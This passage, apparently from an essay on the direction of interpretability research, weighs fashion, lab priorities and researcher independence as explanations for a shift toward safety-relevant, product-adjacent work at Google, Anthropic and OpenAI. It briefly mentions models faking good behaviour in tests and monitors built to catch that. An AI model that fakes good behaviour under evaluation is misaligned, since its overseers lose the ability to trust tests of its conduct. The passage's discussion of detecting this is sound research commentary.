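Fashion probably had some influence, because the people involved form a small circle. Lindsey commented on drafts of both Nanda's announcement and Gao's reply, and Nanda commented on Gao's. But in December 2025 Nanda and colleagues thought most of the field still preferred curiosity-driven science, so they were not following the majority. Fashion is a better explanation for the earlier boom, when sparse autoencoders attracted a lot of money and people before anyone had shown they were useful. Even a commenter who strongly defended interpretability against the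 earlier critique *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

The labs' needs explain more at Anthropic. In November 2026 the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and monitoring, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The interpretability team's priorities had already been changing for a year, so this move can't have started the shift, though both may have been responses to the same dangers. Other labs want such work too. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire's interpretability researchers monitor and debug its training runs.

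Nanda and colleagues say they have a lot of autonomy and deny that they had to prove themselves useful to Google. They point out that researchers outside the labs had argued for the same approach, which makes company pressure a less likely source of the idea. But a team that is free to choose its projects can still notice which ones its employer would welcome. A stronger test of its independence would be whether it also takes on proxy tasks that matter for safety but could delay a release or embarrass the company.

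A lab's needs can also be real safety needs. Everyone is safer if Anthropic can tell when a model is faking good behaviour in a test. Still, the new agenda is closer to the product than the old one. Reliable monitors make a model easier to sell, and a tool that traces bad behaviour to its cause in training might also trace bad answers. Interpretability may therefore have become more capability-adjacent after its researchers stopped following their enthusiasm so freely. When they did follow it, they mostly studied features and circuits that were beautiful and easy to measure, and that on Gao's account did little to make AI more capable.
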